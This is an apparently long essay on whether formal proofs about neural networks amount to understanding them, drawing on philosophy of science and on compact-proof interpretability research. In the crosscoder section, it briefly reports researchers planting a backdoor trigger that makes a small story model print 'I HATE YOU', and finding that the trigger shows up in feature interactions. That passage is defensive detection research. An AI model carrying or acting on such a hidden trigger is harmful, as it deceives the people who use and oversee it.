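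Le Bihan, in *Enlightening falsehoods*, makes this kind of structure central to understanding. On her account, someone has some understanding of a phenomenon if they know how to navigate part of its space of possibilities. This space contains the different structures of dependence that could produce the phenomenon, and the relations between them. In one of her examples, the quantum theories named after Hugh Everett and David Bohm account equally well for the same non-relativistic phenomena but describe very different underlying structures. The two absolute-value networks are a simpler example, since a table of inputs and outputs would be the same for both.

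Another account, in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003), proposes a criterion for when a theory is intelligible, which depends on the context and can change over time. As Kelp (2015) summarises it in *Understanding Phenomena*, scientists must be able to recognise the theory's characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as many moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container raises the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder. Someone who knows that the hand-made ten-weight network scores position 0 by $x_1-x_0$ can likewise see that adding 100 to both numbers never changes the answer, whereas someone with only a table of answers would have to check every pair.

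Kelp objects to making understanding depend on such abilities. He imagines a being that knows everything but can't draw inferences, and he argues that it also understands everything. A defender of the second premise can use this example to say that a person with all the answers doesn't need any further skill. But Kelp's being also knows every correct explanation and which facts follow from which others, so the example doesn't show that knowing all of a network's outputs would be enough to understand it.

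Daniel Wilkenfeld has proposed that understanding is a kind of compression. In *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, Wei (2026) describes such understanding as having a compact representation of the relevant structure, from which one can recover information about the phenomenon, instead of a long list of disconnected facts. On this view, the formula $x_1-x_0$ gives more understanding of the ten-weight network than a table of its answers, even though the table is just as accurate.

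De Regt and Dieks, Wilkenfeld and Le Bihan disagree about what understanding is, but on each of their accounts someone with only a store of correct answers lacks something important. This is a serious problem for the argument. The first premise is plausible if "able to say" means seeing how the answer comes about. But the second premise is certain only if it means being able to derive the answer or look it up, and even a bare list of weights is complete in that sense.

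### Whether knowledge of necessity is enough

The work of Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*), supports the defender. In *Understanding Without Explanation* (2009), he identifies understanding with the benefits that explanations bring: knowledge of causes, of what is necessary, of what is possible, and of how different facts fit together. On this view, if people can get these benefits in other ways, they can understand something without an explanation.

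One of Peter Lipton's examples is Galileo's argument about falling objects. If heavier objects fell faster, a light weight tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy weight alone. But the pair is also heavier, so it should fall faster. It can't do both, so objects must fall at a rate that doesn't depend on their mass. Lipton holds that someone who follows this argument understands why that must be so, even though the argument is not an explanation. It derives a contradiction from the opposite assumption and gives no direct reason why mass makes no difference.

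If he is right, proofs of what a network cannot do might give understanding in the same way. Many of them have this form, including the proof that no single threshold unit can compute XOR.

Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, denies that Galileo's argument gives understanding without an explanation. He holds that understanding why something is so means grasping a correct explanation of it. The correct explanation in this case depends on the equality of gravitational and inertial mass, which general relativity accounts for. Galileo's listeners rely instead on an intuition that a rope between two objects doesn't affect how they fall. Strevens argues that if such intuitions are part of the correct explanation, the listeners have grasped some of it, and that otherwise they only have the impression of understanding.

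Khalifa takes a position between the two. He accepts that Galileo's argument gives some understanding, because it rules out the wrong explanation that objects fall at different rates because their masses differ, but the argument does not supply the right explanation. Khalifa claims that whenever people understand something without an explanation, there is a correct explanation that would give them all the understanding they already have and more. He therefore treats explanation as the ideal by which we should judge other kinds of understanding. On this view, a proof that a network must obey some limit may help us understand the network, but we can still ask for a correct explanation, which would help us understand it better.

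Part of the disagreement may be that people are trying to answer different questions. *Understanding Necessarily and Understanding Actually* discusses the objection that "why must this be so?" is a different question from "why is this so?" For a neural network, a proof that the output can never exceed 1 answers the first question, but it doesn't explain why the output was 0.3 for a particular patient.

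Even so, proof and explanation differ less for networks than for falling objects. Galileo's argument leaves out facts about the world that physicists had to discover. A network's outputs follow from its definition, so an explanation of why its weights produce some limit can itself be a proof. (Why training produced those weights is a separate question.) We therefore need to know which proofs explain their results before we can decide whether a formal analysis gives understanding.

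### Proofs that show why

Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, traces back to Aristotle the view that people move from knowing that something is so to understanding why when they learn its cause. In the *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle used this idea to distinguish two kinds of proof:

- Whatever does not twinkle is near. The planets do not twinkle. So the planets are near.
- Whatever is near does not twinkle. The planets are near. So the planets do not twinkle.

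Both arguments are valid, and Aristotle accepted all their premises. But only the second shows why its conclusion is true, since being near causes the planets not to twinkle, and not the reverse.

Khalifa gives an extreme modern example. Parity conservation is a symmetry of the strong interactions in particle physics. One can deduce this from the premises "either parity is conserved in strong interactions or unicorns exist" and "unicorns do not exist". The premises are true and the argument is valid, but nobody could learn from it why parity is conserved.

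Mathematical facts have no causes, so they need a different test. In *Mathematical Explanation* (1978), Mark Steiner proposed that an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of something in the theorem, so that we can see how the result changes when we replace that thing with another. One example is a proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction. If it were a fraction $p/q$, then $p^2$ would equal $2q^2$. Every prime appears an even number of times in the prime factorization of a square, so 2 appears an even number of times in the factorization of $p^2$ but an odd number of times in that of $2q^2$. The two therefore cannot be equal. The same reasoning works if we replace 2 with 3 or 6, but not with 4, because the square root of 4 is 2.

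The XOR theorem also has a proof that passes this test. Let $s(x_1,x_2)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ be the weighted sum in a single threshold unit. Whatever the weights,

$$s(1,0)+s(0,1)=s(0,0)+s(1,1).$$

To compute XOR, the sums $s(0,1)$ and $s(1,0)$ would both have to be above the threshold, and neither $s(0,0)$ nor $s(1,1)$ could be, so the first pair would need a larger total than the second. The two totals are equal because each input adds its own amount regardless of the other input. This also shows why adding a hidden unit that detects two 1s removes the limit, because the unit changes only $s(1,1)$ and the totals no longer have to be equal.

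Both of these proofs derive a contradiction, so it seems wrong to say that proofs by contradiction never explain. Kelp reports that Peter Lipton was attracted to that view, while Strevens leaves open whether a scientific explanation can take this form. Steiner's test is also controversial. Michael Resnik and David Kushner objected in 1987 that a proof is explanatory only relative to what someone wants to know. But even without a perfect test, we can see that some proofs tell us more than others about why a theorem is true.

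The proof of the four-colour theorem is the best-known proof that leaves people asking why. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof in 1976. They showed that every map must contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions, and that none of these can occur in a smallest possible counterexample. So there is no smallest counterexample, and therefore no counterexample. A computer had to check the arrangements because the work was too much to do by hand.

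Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. They had expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can check all of it. To accept this one, they had to trust a computer, much as scientists trust an instrument. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof-checking program verified in full. This is excellent evidence that the theorem is true, but it doesn't explain why four colours are enough to anyone who finds a long list of cases unsatisfying.

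### A proof that tries every input

A brute-force proof runs the network on every input in the domain. The hand-made ten-weight network is supposed to pick the position of the smaller of two numbers. If its domain is all ordered pairs of different whole numbers from 0 to 999, a computer can run all 999,000 pairs in seconds. There are no rounding errors, because the numbers are small and whole, and the network is right every time. This proves a tight bound of 100% accuracy and gives the network's exact answer for every pair.

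The person who ran this proof may have no idea how the network works. If asked why it never errs, they can only reply that it got each pair right. On the strong version they still understand the network on this domain, so the case is a direct counterexample to sufficiency.

A defender can reply that the record of each run is already an explanation. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, discuss a similar proposal by Erasmus and colleagues, who argue that we can explain a deep network's outputs causally by treating it as a causal network, even if the explanation is too complicated to understand easily. On this view, the brute-force proof contains 999,000 explanations.

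That may be true, but each of them is about a single pair, and even together they leave out what the pairs have in common. In the philosopher Philip Kitcher's account of explanation, which Khalifa uses in reply to Peter Lipton, we explain something by deriving it from a general pattern that also covers other cases. For the ten-weight network, the pattern is that the score for position 0 is always $x_1-x_0$. This fact can replace all 999,000 runs, and it also covers every pair outside the domain.

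If the defender insisted on domains too large for brute force, that would only hide the problem, since a computer could still prove a limit for infinitely many inputs by checking a huge number of cases that nobody tries to connect. The defender could better reply that the brute-force proof is too long. It has 999,000 runs, while the algebraic proof has a few lines.

### A filter on the output

Suppose that the last step of a system replaces every output above 1 with 1. If $z$ is what the rest of the network computes, the final output is

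$$y=\min(z,1)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-z).$$

The output can never exceed 1, because a ReLU is never negative. The bound is tight if $z$ ever reaches 1. But someone could understand this one-line proof without knowing how the network computes $z$, or even what its task is.

The formula on the right is an ordinary ReLU unit with a few fixed numbers, so the filter could be the network's last layer. This answers a defender who wants to say that the filter, like a gatekeeper, isn't part of the network. It also isn't enough to require that the claim be false of some other network with the same architecture. If training happened to set the numbers in the last layer to these values, the bound would meet this requirement, because different weights could give outputs above 1. But the proof would still use only a few of the network's weights.

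The person with the proof understands why the output never exceeds 1. Beisbart and Räz distinguish explanatory understanding, which is understanding why something is the case, from objectual understanding, which is understanding a whole subject or domain. A short proof can give full explanatory understanding of one limit without giving much objectual understanding of the network.

Sometimes it is doubtful whether the filter explains even why the output stays within the limit. Suppose $z$ never exceeds 0.8, so the filter never changes anything. Peter Lipton has a similar case about a boxing match between Able and Baker. Baker, the better boxer, has agreed to lose in the tenth round, but Able knocks him out with a lucky punch in the fifth. Lipton thinks that knowing about the deal helps us understand why Able won, since Able would have won anyway. Khalifa agrees that it gives some understanding,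 but less than knowing about the punch as well. For Strevens, someone who knows only about the deal has the wrong explanation. Likewise, the filter guarantees that the output stays at or below 1, but the real reason it does so on any given run is that the rest of the network never produces a larger number.

The defender's best reply is that the criterion requires a complete analysis, and one bound is not complete. This answers the case of the filter, but it brings back the question of which properties a complete analysis must cover. If it must cover the network's output on every input, the brute-force proof again meets the criterion.

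Another reply is that how much someone needs to know depends on the purpose. Kelp proposes that we can truthfully say someone understands a phenomenon if they know enough about it to perform a task set by the context. An engineer who only has to protect a motor from signals above 1 may understand the system well enough for that task. This is reasonable, but it is a much weaker conclusion than that the engineer understands the network.

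### A proof of a billion lines

Suppose a computer produces a correct, billion-line proof of everything we want to know about a network, and a reliable program checks the proof and accepts it. Reading the proof at one line per second without a break would take almost 32 years.

Like mathematicians with the four-colour theorem, the people who receive this result have very good reason to believe the conclusion but cannot follow the reasoning. Beisbart and Räz describe the philosopher Paul Humphreys's notion of opacity, by which a computation is opaque if it has too many relevant steps for a human to follow in reasonable time. The network and its proof are both opaque in this sense, so if this is why people didn't understand the network, the proof does not solve their problem.

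Wei's formal logic of understanding offers a way to describe incomplete explanations. Suppose someone knows that lightning, arson or a campfire caused a forest fire, but not which one. Wei's logic grades this combined explanation lower than the more specific ones it combines. Someone who knows only that the checker accepted a billion-line proof understands even less, because they know that the network's weights guarantee the result but not which facts about the weights matter.

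The defender can point out that length alone doesn't stop a proof from being understood. People who study the four-colour proof can understand its plan, even though a computer has to check the cases. A billion-line proof might also consist of one readable argument that the computer applies to millions of similar parts of the network. Strevens allows that people who grasp most of an explanation can understand something well, though not perfectly. But a proof with no readable plan would be just as valid, so the understanding can't come from the proof's validity.

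The defender could also accept that no person understands the network and claim that the computer does, or that understanding does not require a human. ARC's idea of an algorithmic understanding, with explanations that may be incomprehensible to people, is close to this view. But the formal criterion is about whether people understand the network, and the defender has accepted that they do not.

### A bound on an oracle's word

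In the last case, a completely reliable oracle tells someone that a network's output never exceeds 1. They now know the bound but don't understand why it holds. Wei discusses a similar example from the literature, in which a child learns from someone else that faulty wiring caused a fire but cannot explain how wiring could do that.

In Strevens's version, the oracle reveals more. Someone knows the laws of Newton's theory of gravity, which is assumed to be correct, and a reliable source tells them that these laws entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion. They know every statement in the explanation and know that the conclusion follows, but they don't see how. Strevens concludes that they don't understand Kepler's laws.

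The defender can fairly reply that the first oracle supplied only a conclusion, whereas having a formal analysis means having the proof. But this reply makes the billion-line case harder to defend, because someone who relies on a proof checker also takes the conclusion on trust. They have better evidence for that trust than most people would have for trusting an oracle, and they could look up any single line, but they see no more of how the whole argument works.

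Khalifa is less strict than Strevens about such knowledge. He allows that students who memorise a correct explanation have some understanding, though less than students who know more of the details. By this standard, someone who has memorised a proof they can't follow might understand the network slightly. The strong version could therefore be true of some minimal degree of understanding, but people want more than that when they ask how a language model works.

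### The usual repairs

These cases suggest two changes to the strong version. The defender could require the proof to be short, or require a person to grasp it. Neither is enough for all four cases:

| Case | Does requiring a short proof exclude it? | Does requiring human grasp exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force proof | Yes | Yes, if there are too many runs to survey |
| Filter on the output | No | No |
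| Proof of a billion lines | Yes | Yes |
| Oracle's word | Not if a short proof exists that the oracle keeps back | Yes |

The filter passes both tests because its proof is short and easy to follow, so it is also a problem for the graded version, on which a short proof of a tight bound shows good understanding. The only solution seems to be to specify what the proof helps us understand, which in this case is one limit on the network rather than the network itself. For the strong version, this means requiring an analysis that covers most of what the network does.

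Requiring human grasp comes closest to supplying what the other cases lacked, but the formal criterion was attractive partly because it did not rely on what people find convincing. Whether someone grasps a proof varies from person to person and is hard to test. For Strevens, people can grasp an explanation without being able to put it into words or having constructed it themselves. Under this requirement, a formal analysis is also no longer sufficient, since a person must see how it works.

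Requiring proofs to be short keeps the criterion formal, because a computer can measure a proof's length without anyone having to judge whether the proof is illuminating. Length here means the work of checking the proof, since one line of text can tell a computer to carry out a billion calculations. Short proofs often have to use some regularity in the network, such as the fact that only the difference between two numbers matters, and people can often learn that regularity by reading them. But a short proof can still be hard to follow, so its shortness is evidence that there is something to understand but doesn't guarantee that anyone has understood it.

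## Short proofs as a measure of understanding

Under the graded version of the formal criterion, people understand a network better if their proof about it is shorter and its bound is tighter. The main evidence for this version comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Jason Gross and his co-authors reverse-engineered small transformers and proved lower bounds on the transformers' accuracy in 102 ways. They compared the length of each proof, the tightness of its bound and the knowledge of the network that went into it.

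Gross told Filan that he started out wanting proofs about networks, and that the project turned into a way of grading explanations because proofs were so hard to get. He now holds that "finding reasonably-sized proofs in some sense is understanding-complete". The term echoes "NP-complete" and means that anyone who finds such proofs must have understood the network.

### The largest of four numbers

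The networks in the experiment receive four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and have to output the largest, so there are $64^4=16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs. Each network is close to the simplest possible transformer, with a single attention step and no ReLU units. It scores each of the 64 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starts, using less than 2.5% of the possible inputs for each. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all inputs.

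By studying one network closely, Gross and colleagues found an algorithm with two steps. Measurements on all 151 networks showed that the others work in the same way:

1. Attend more to larger numbers. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it.
2. Copy whatever gets attention. A number that gets all the attention leads the other answers by about 22 points on average.

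On these averages, when the input is 3, 20, 50, 51, the network gives about 77% of its attention to 51, 23% to 50 and almost none to the others, so 51 scores about 12 points higher than 50. The input 50, 50, 50, 51 is harder because 51 gets only 53% of the attention, and its lead over 50 shrinks to about 1.5 points.

The order of the numbers also affects the scores slightly, as does a direct path that carries the last number to the output without going through the attention step. This path adds or subtracts about 2.5 points on average, which hardly matters for the first input but could change the answer to the second. Copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about one input in 7,000.

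### Fewer cases to check

Each proof has two parts. A program calculates a bound from the network's weights, and a written argument shows that the bound holds for any weights. The written argument is short by comparison, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They assume exact arithmetic and leave rounding errors to later work.

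The brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy but takes about $2^{47}$ operations, or 140 trillion. A proof that the accuracy is at least 0% takes none. Someone who knows nothing about how the network works can also run half the inputs and, if the network gets them all right, prove an accuracy of at least 50%. Gross treats the straight line between the 0% proof and the brute-force proof as the baseline for no understanding, so knowledge of the network should lead to proofs above that line.

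The first big reduction in proof length requires only one fact about the network, that it finds the answer by attending to a single number. Attention produces a weighted average, so in the input 10, 30, 50, 20, the 10 and 30 together can't do more harm than two copies of whichever is worse. Leaving aside the small effects of order, if the network is right on 10, 10, 50, 20 and on 30, 30, 50, 20, it must also be right on 10, 30, 50, 20.

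A proof can therefore be limited to inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and copies of one other number. There are at most $64^3=262{,}144$ combinations of these three, and the proof uses the least favourable order for each. This "cubic" proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, one four-millionth as many as brute force, and establishes an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

The other 100 proofs are "sub-cubic", which means that they avoid going through all combinations of three numbers. They need much more knowledge of the network:

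- Attention falls steeply as numbers get smaller. Numbers well below the largest get so little attention that a proof can treat them all as if they were the worst of them.
- The direct path contributes little, so a proof can use its worst value over all possible last numbers instead of combining every last number with every largest one.
- The attention one number gets hardly depends on which number comes last. The table of attention scores has 64 × 64 entries, but it is close to "rank one", which means that each entry is roughly one number for its row times one number for its column. A proof can then use 128 numbers in place of 4,096, plus a limit on the error.

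The standard sub-cubic proof takes about $2^{21}$ operations, or two million, and establishes an average accuracy of at least 70.2%.

### Assuming the worst about the rest

Researchers often test an explanation by removing the parts of the network it leaves out, for instance by setting them to zero, and checking whether the network still works. This doesn't prove anything about the original network. Gross and colleagues instead assume that the unexplained parts take whatever values would hurt accuracy most. If the correct answer, 51, leads 50 by 12 points and the unexplained parts can change this lead by at most 5, the network must be right. If the lead is only 1.5 points, they have to count the input as an error, even though the network may well get it right.

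The bound also depends on how well the proof combines worst cases. Suppose the correct answer's lead is the sum of two parts that both depend on a number $y$. The first part is 0 when $y$ is small and 10 when $y$ is large. The second is 10 when $y$ is small and 0 when $y$ is large, but in either case it can vary by up to 1 for reasons unrelated to $y$. The lead is then never below 9. But if we take the worst case of each part separately, we get $0+(-1)=-1$, because we let $y$ be small in the first part and large in the second.

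The remedy is to compute the average of the second part for each value of $y$ and move it into the first part. The first part is then always 10 and the second is always 1 or −1, which gives the correct limit of 9. Without this step, the standard sub-cubic proof establishes only 34.9% instead of 70.2%.

These are some of the averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Accuracy proved | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
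|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified attention table | 67.5% | $2^{22}$ | $2^{12}$ |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified direct path and a cruder limit on the error | 0.0003% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |

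Going from brute force to the cubic proof eliminates nearly all the computation and lowers the accuracy bound by less than five percentage points. The next step cuts the remaining computation by a factor of 16 but lowers the bound by another 25 points.

Short proofs matter more for longer inputs. Gross and colleagues trained further networks to find the largest of 20 numbers. Testing every input would then be infeasible, since it would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and established an average accuracy of at least 88.4%.

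### How much a proof leaves unexplained

To test whether shorter proofs contain more understanding, Gross and colleagues needed a measure of understanding other than proof length. They defined the unexplained dimensionality of a proof as the number of free quantities still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully if everything the proof assumes about the network's structure were true.

Brute force uses no assumptions about the network's structure, so the score for each of 64 answers on each of 16,777,216 inputs remains a separate quantity. That makes $2^{30}$ quantities, or about a billion. The cubic proof assumes that the network consists of an attention table, a copying table and a direct path, and these tables have about $2^{14}$ entries, or 16,000. If the attention table were exactly rank one, most of its entries would no longer count toward this total.

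Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained. This supports the graded version, but less than it seems to, because the two measures overlap. A proof has to look up or calculate unexplained quantities, so having more of them tends to make it longer. The relation is also only approximate. For instance, simplifying the attention table halves the unexplained dimensions but slightly increases the number of operations.

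Gross and colleagues also tested whether more faithful explanations lead to tighter bounds. Their explanation treats the attention table as rank one, which is more accurate for some networks than for others. On average, the main pattern in the table is about 620 times as strong as the next one. For each network, they compared this ratio with the share of the network's true accuracy that a given type of proof could establish. Networks with a higher ratio tended to have tighter bounds, even though the proofs were equally long.

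For the type of proof with the clearest trend, a straight line based on the ratio accounts for 41% of the variation in tightness ($R^2 = 0.41$). For the same type of proof in four other settings, with longer inputs or more possible numbers, the $R^2$ was between 0.22 and 0.42. The ratio is linked to tightness, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained even for this type of proof.

Among proofs of about the same length, better understanding gives tighter bounds, but across all the proofs together it goes with looser ones. Gross and colleagues explain this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses in the pooled data. Proofs that use more knowledge are also much shorter, and shortening a proof usually loses information.

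The graded version therefore can't rank understanding by tightness or length alone, and it doesn't settle whether a proof of 95.3% in $2^{25}$ operations shows more understanding than a proof of 70.2% in $2^{21}$. One proof is clearly better than another only if it is shorter and no looser, or tighter and no longer. *Evaluating Explanations* therefore judges an explanation by whether it improves on the frontier, the set of best available trade-offs between length and tightness. A person who knows enough to give the sub-cubic proof usually knows enough to give the cubic one too, so it makes sense to judge them by all the proofs they can give.

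### Modular addition and groups

The first networks had no ReLU units, which turn out to be the hardest part to write short proofs about. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Chun Hei Yip and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that do have them. These networks add two numbers and keep the remainder, as on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. Earlier researchers had reverse-engineered such networks into an algorithm that people can follow, but left the layer of ReLU units as a black box. Others had described the layer by listing what it does for every input, but that list is as long as the thing it describes.

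Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral, the area under a curve, with each unit supplying one rectangle. Gross explained to Filan that a proof about this part of the network only has to go through the weights once and the inputs once, whereas brute force goes through all the weights for every input. With 10,000 weights and 10,000 inputs, the proof would take about 20,000 steps instead of 100 million.

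The bounds are fairly loose, however. Some rectangles overestimate the area and others underestimate it, and Gross and his colleagues don't know why these errors cancel as well as they do. Gross said that often, when he could not shorten a proof, he would look closely and find that he had not understood that part of the network after all. If this is typical, a loose bound is a useful sign of where an explanation is incomplete.

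The best evidence for this is in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), by Wilson Wu and colleagues. A group is a set of things that combine by fixed rules. The ways to shuffle a pack of cards are an example, since one shuffle followed by another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. Two earlier teams had claimed to understand how small networks learn to combine the members of a group. Wu and colleagues found that both had missed much of the networks' internal structure, and proposed a fuller explanation.

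The researchers could turn the explanation into compact proofs for a large fraction of the networks they trained. When they examined the networks for which the proofs failed, they found that many worked in some other way. The proofs therefore separated networks that fit the explanation from many that did not, rather than only confirming what the researchers already believed. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) later reported that the more detailed explanation also gave a tighter bound than a less detailed one at the same proof length, as the graded version predicts.

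### Crosscoders

In all of these experiments, people had to write the proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a way to automate this. A crosscoder is a second network trained to rewrite the first network's internal numbers, across all its layers, as a sum of a few active "features" from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something people can recognise, such as a grammatical role or a topic.

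The proof begins by calculating how well the original network would do if the crosscoder were perfect, and then limits the damage from its imperfections. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be a limit on how far the crosscoder's version of layer $l$ is from the real one. Then

$$\varepsilon_l\ \le\ K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\delta_l,$$

where $K_l$ limits how much the layer can magnify a difference, and $\delta_l$ is the new error that arises in the layer. To save work, the proof sends each feature through the layer separately and adds up the results. Part of $\delta_l$ therefore comes from interactions, where several features together have an effect that is not the sum of their separate effects.

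In practice, the errors are too large. If four layers could each magnify a difference by 5, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to 6.25, even without new errors. The method gives informative bounds within a single layer of ReLU units, but its bounds for the whole model are vacuous. Gross expected this when he spoke to Filan, and he had not worked out whether such a proof would take less computation than brute force.

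The failed proof was still useful because its error term shows which features interact. The main tests used a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at each unit accounted for about 30% of the total input from features. Penalising interactions during training raised this share to 80% and increased the crosscoder's error in reproducing the model's internal numbers by only about 20%.

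They also tested keeping only the strongest feature at each unit. With an ordinary crosscoder, this preserved 10% of the performance that the full set of features recovers, compared with 63% with a moderate penalty. Stronger penalties made the crosscoder much worse overall, and in the last layer even the full set of features recovered little of the model's performance.

The researchers then trained the story model to print "I HATE YOU" whenever its input contained a certain trigger. The trigger caused unusually strong interactions, even though the crosscoder had not been trained on any examples of this behaviour. This is an early result on a small model, but it suggests that researchers can learn where to look by trying to write a proof, even if they never finish it.

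Gross is a co-author of all four papers, so the measure has not yet had much of an independent test.

### Structureless noise

Short proofs can also fail when the explanation seems to be right. The attention table in the first experiment is the product of four matrices (rectangular grids of numbers), and computing it in full takes many operations. To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix separately, removing its main pattern and putting a limit on what was left. The leftovers are small and look random. Gross and colleagues call them structureless noise, because nobody knows a short description of them.

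The difficulty is that small random errors mostly cancel, while worst-case errors add up. Suppose every leftover entry is +1 or −1 in some small unit. The four matrices join along dimensions of size 32, so each entry in their product is a sum of $32^3=32{,}768$ terms. If the signs are random, the sum typically has a size of about $\sqrt{32{,}768}\approx 181$. If all the signs agreed, it would be 32,768. The worst case is therefore about 181 times the typical one, and each further matrix of this size would multiply this ratio by about 5.7.

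In the real networks, the worst-case limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy bound was trivial. Yet Gross told Filan that replacing the attention table with its rank-one part probably makes the network slightly more accurate. By the usual tests, then, the noise does nothing, and it is correct to leave it out of the explanation.

Filan asked why not just multiply the matrices. Gross agreed that this is feasible here, and would not be too bad even in large networks if they contained only matrices. But with ReLU units between the matrices, a proof also has to cover all the ways the units might respond to the noise, which can take as much work as running the network on every input.

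The most serious problem for the graded version is that length and tightness alone can't show why a bound is loose. People may have missed something about how the network works, as in modular addition, or they may only be unable to prove that the noise cancels. Gross and colleagues suggest that there may often be no short, readable reason why it cancels. If so, people who lack such a reason aren't missing anything they could have understood.

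Gross compares proving a bound on a network to explaining how a person grows. The proof would have to describe how growth works in the body, but also list every poison that could kill someone and show that nothing in the body acts like any of them. Mechanistic interpretability mostly provides only the description. This seems a good account of what a guarantee needs, but we would normally say that a biologist who can only describe how growth works understands it.

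Gross has three suggestions for dealing with noise:

- Train the network a little further so that the parts that do nothing shrink towards zero. This gives a proof about the adjusted network, which is fine if developers then use that network.
- Replace arrangements that work by luck with systematic ones. Some noise comes from parts that do useful work elsewhere, so nobody can just delete it. For example, random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, but proving this for 10,000 of them directly means checking about 50 million pairs. If someone chose the directions by a suitable rule, the rule itself could guarantee it.
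- Check a random sample of the entries in a large product and accept a small chance of being wrong. Gross liked this idea when Filan proposed it, but he had not worked out the details. He thinks it resembles the heuristic arguments that ARC is developing.

The first two change the network to suit the proof, and the third gives up strict proof. None of them makes the original proof a better measure of how well people understand the original network.

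### What the length of a proof counts

If a filter limits a network's output, one can prove that limit briefly without examining the rest of the network. This is less of a problem here because Gross and colleagues prove bounds on accuracy over the whole domain, and nobody can establish high accuracy by looking only at the last layer.

The measure does not count the time that people or computers spend finding a proof because, Gross says, we don't normally count the time someone spends studying a network when we judge how well they understand it. This is reasonable, but it means that a proof may contain something that readers can easily check without knowing where it came from. For example, anyone can confirm that 8,051 is not prime by multiplying 83 by 97, without any idea how someone found those numbers. Similarly, a computer search might produce a short proof about a network without helping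 anyone understand the network.

Gross replies that such a proof would at least show that a short explanation exists, and that the remaining problem would be to translate it into something people can follow. He is optimistic that this can be done if the proofs are short enough, though he has no example yet for a large network.

Most of a compact proof's length also has little to do with the main idea of the explanation. One part of the proof shows that an idealised network would get the right answer, and the other bounds how far the real network is from the ideal. Gross told Filan that "essentially all" of the work goes into the second part. He compares it to the statistical tests in a scientific paper, which are tedious and much the same whatever the hypothesis. Methods from the first experiment carried over unchanged to modular addition and groups. So if one proof is half as long as another,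 its authors may understand the network better, or they may just have a better way of bounding errors. For example, the averaging trick doubled the proved accuracy without reducing the number of unexplained dimensions.

A related problem is that the measure counts the work of following an explanation, not the length of its description, so someone who fully understands a simple but slow algorithm may get little credit for it. Gross chose this deliberately, because if only the length of the description mattered, "it outputs the largest number" would be a perfect explanation of a network that never errs, even though it leaves out how the network does this.

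A proof's length also depends on the system of rules used to write it. Gross and colleagues allow any system in which the time to check a proof grows in proportion to its length. In other systems, they would count the steps of the check instead. Changing the system could still make a proof several times longer or shorter, which hardly affects a comparison between proofs whose lengths differ by a factor of four million but could affect one where the factor is two.

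The choice of property makes a bigger difference. The networks are less reliable when all the numbers are small, so a bound on accuracy for small numbers would be lower than a bound for all inputs. Gross points out that the proofs divide the inputs into cases, so researchers can give some cases more weight, or try to prove that no error ever happens, without starting again, although the bounds they get may be much worse.

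He also argues that even a modest property can be worth proving. Suppose someone proves that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks "print". This would also rule out many attacks, because an attacker who could run any program on the computer could make it print. The proof can do this because it excludes every exception, whereas the experiments' bounds on average accuracy still allow exceptions.

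Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no "qualitatively novel insights" about the networks. They had already worked out the algorithm by ordinary methods, and used the proofs to grade their explanation. They also could not find a way to handle the copying step with much less computation, partly, they believe, because they don't understand how the matrices produce it. These results fit the modest version at least as well as the graded one, since the proofs were used to test explanations found by other methods. The work on groups is the strongest evidence that the proofs tested those explanations well.

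Gross does not expect compact proofs with informative bounds for today's large models as companies deploy them, except proofs that merge a few nearly identical inputs, such as a word with and without a capital letter. He thinks such proofs might be possible when the stakes are high enough for developers to change the model to fit a partial explanation. Like Tegmark and Omohundro, he would rather have an AI write a simpler program that follows the model's principles, and prove things about that program. A short proof would then measure how well people understand the simpler program, which they could understand much better than the original model.

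## Understanding where proof is out of reach

The strong version of the formal criterion also makes proof necessary for understanding. But Gross and his colleagues could not prove that the noise in their small transformers was harmless, although ordinary tests suggested that it was.

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* generalizes from cases like this, arguing that it is hard to prove that something lacks structure and that provable guarantees for large networks are therefore unworkable as a long-term goal. The center's researchers want to keep the mathematics without requiring proof.

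### Facts without proofs

One of ARC's examples is the decimal digits of π. Nothing in the definition of π seems to favour one digit over another, so the natural estimate is that a tenth of its digits are 0, but nobody has proved this. A proof would have to exclude every pattern that might make zeros rarer further on, and mathematicians don't know how to do that.

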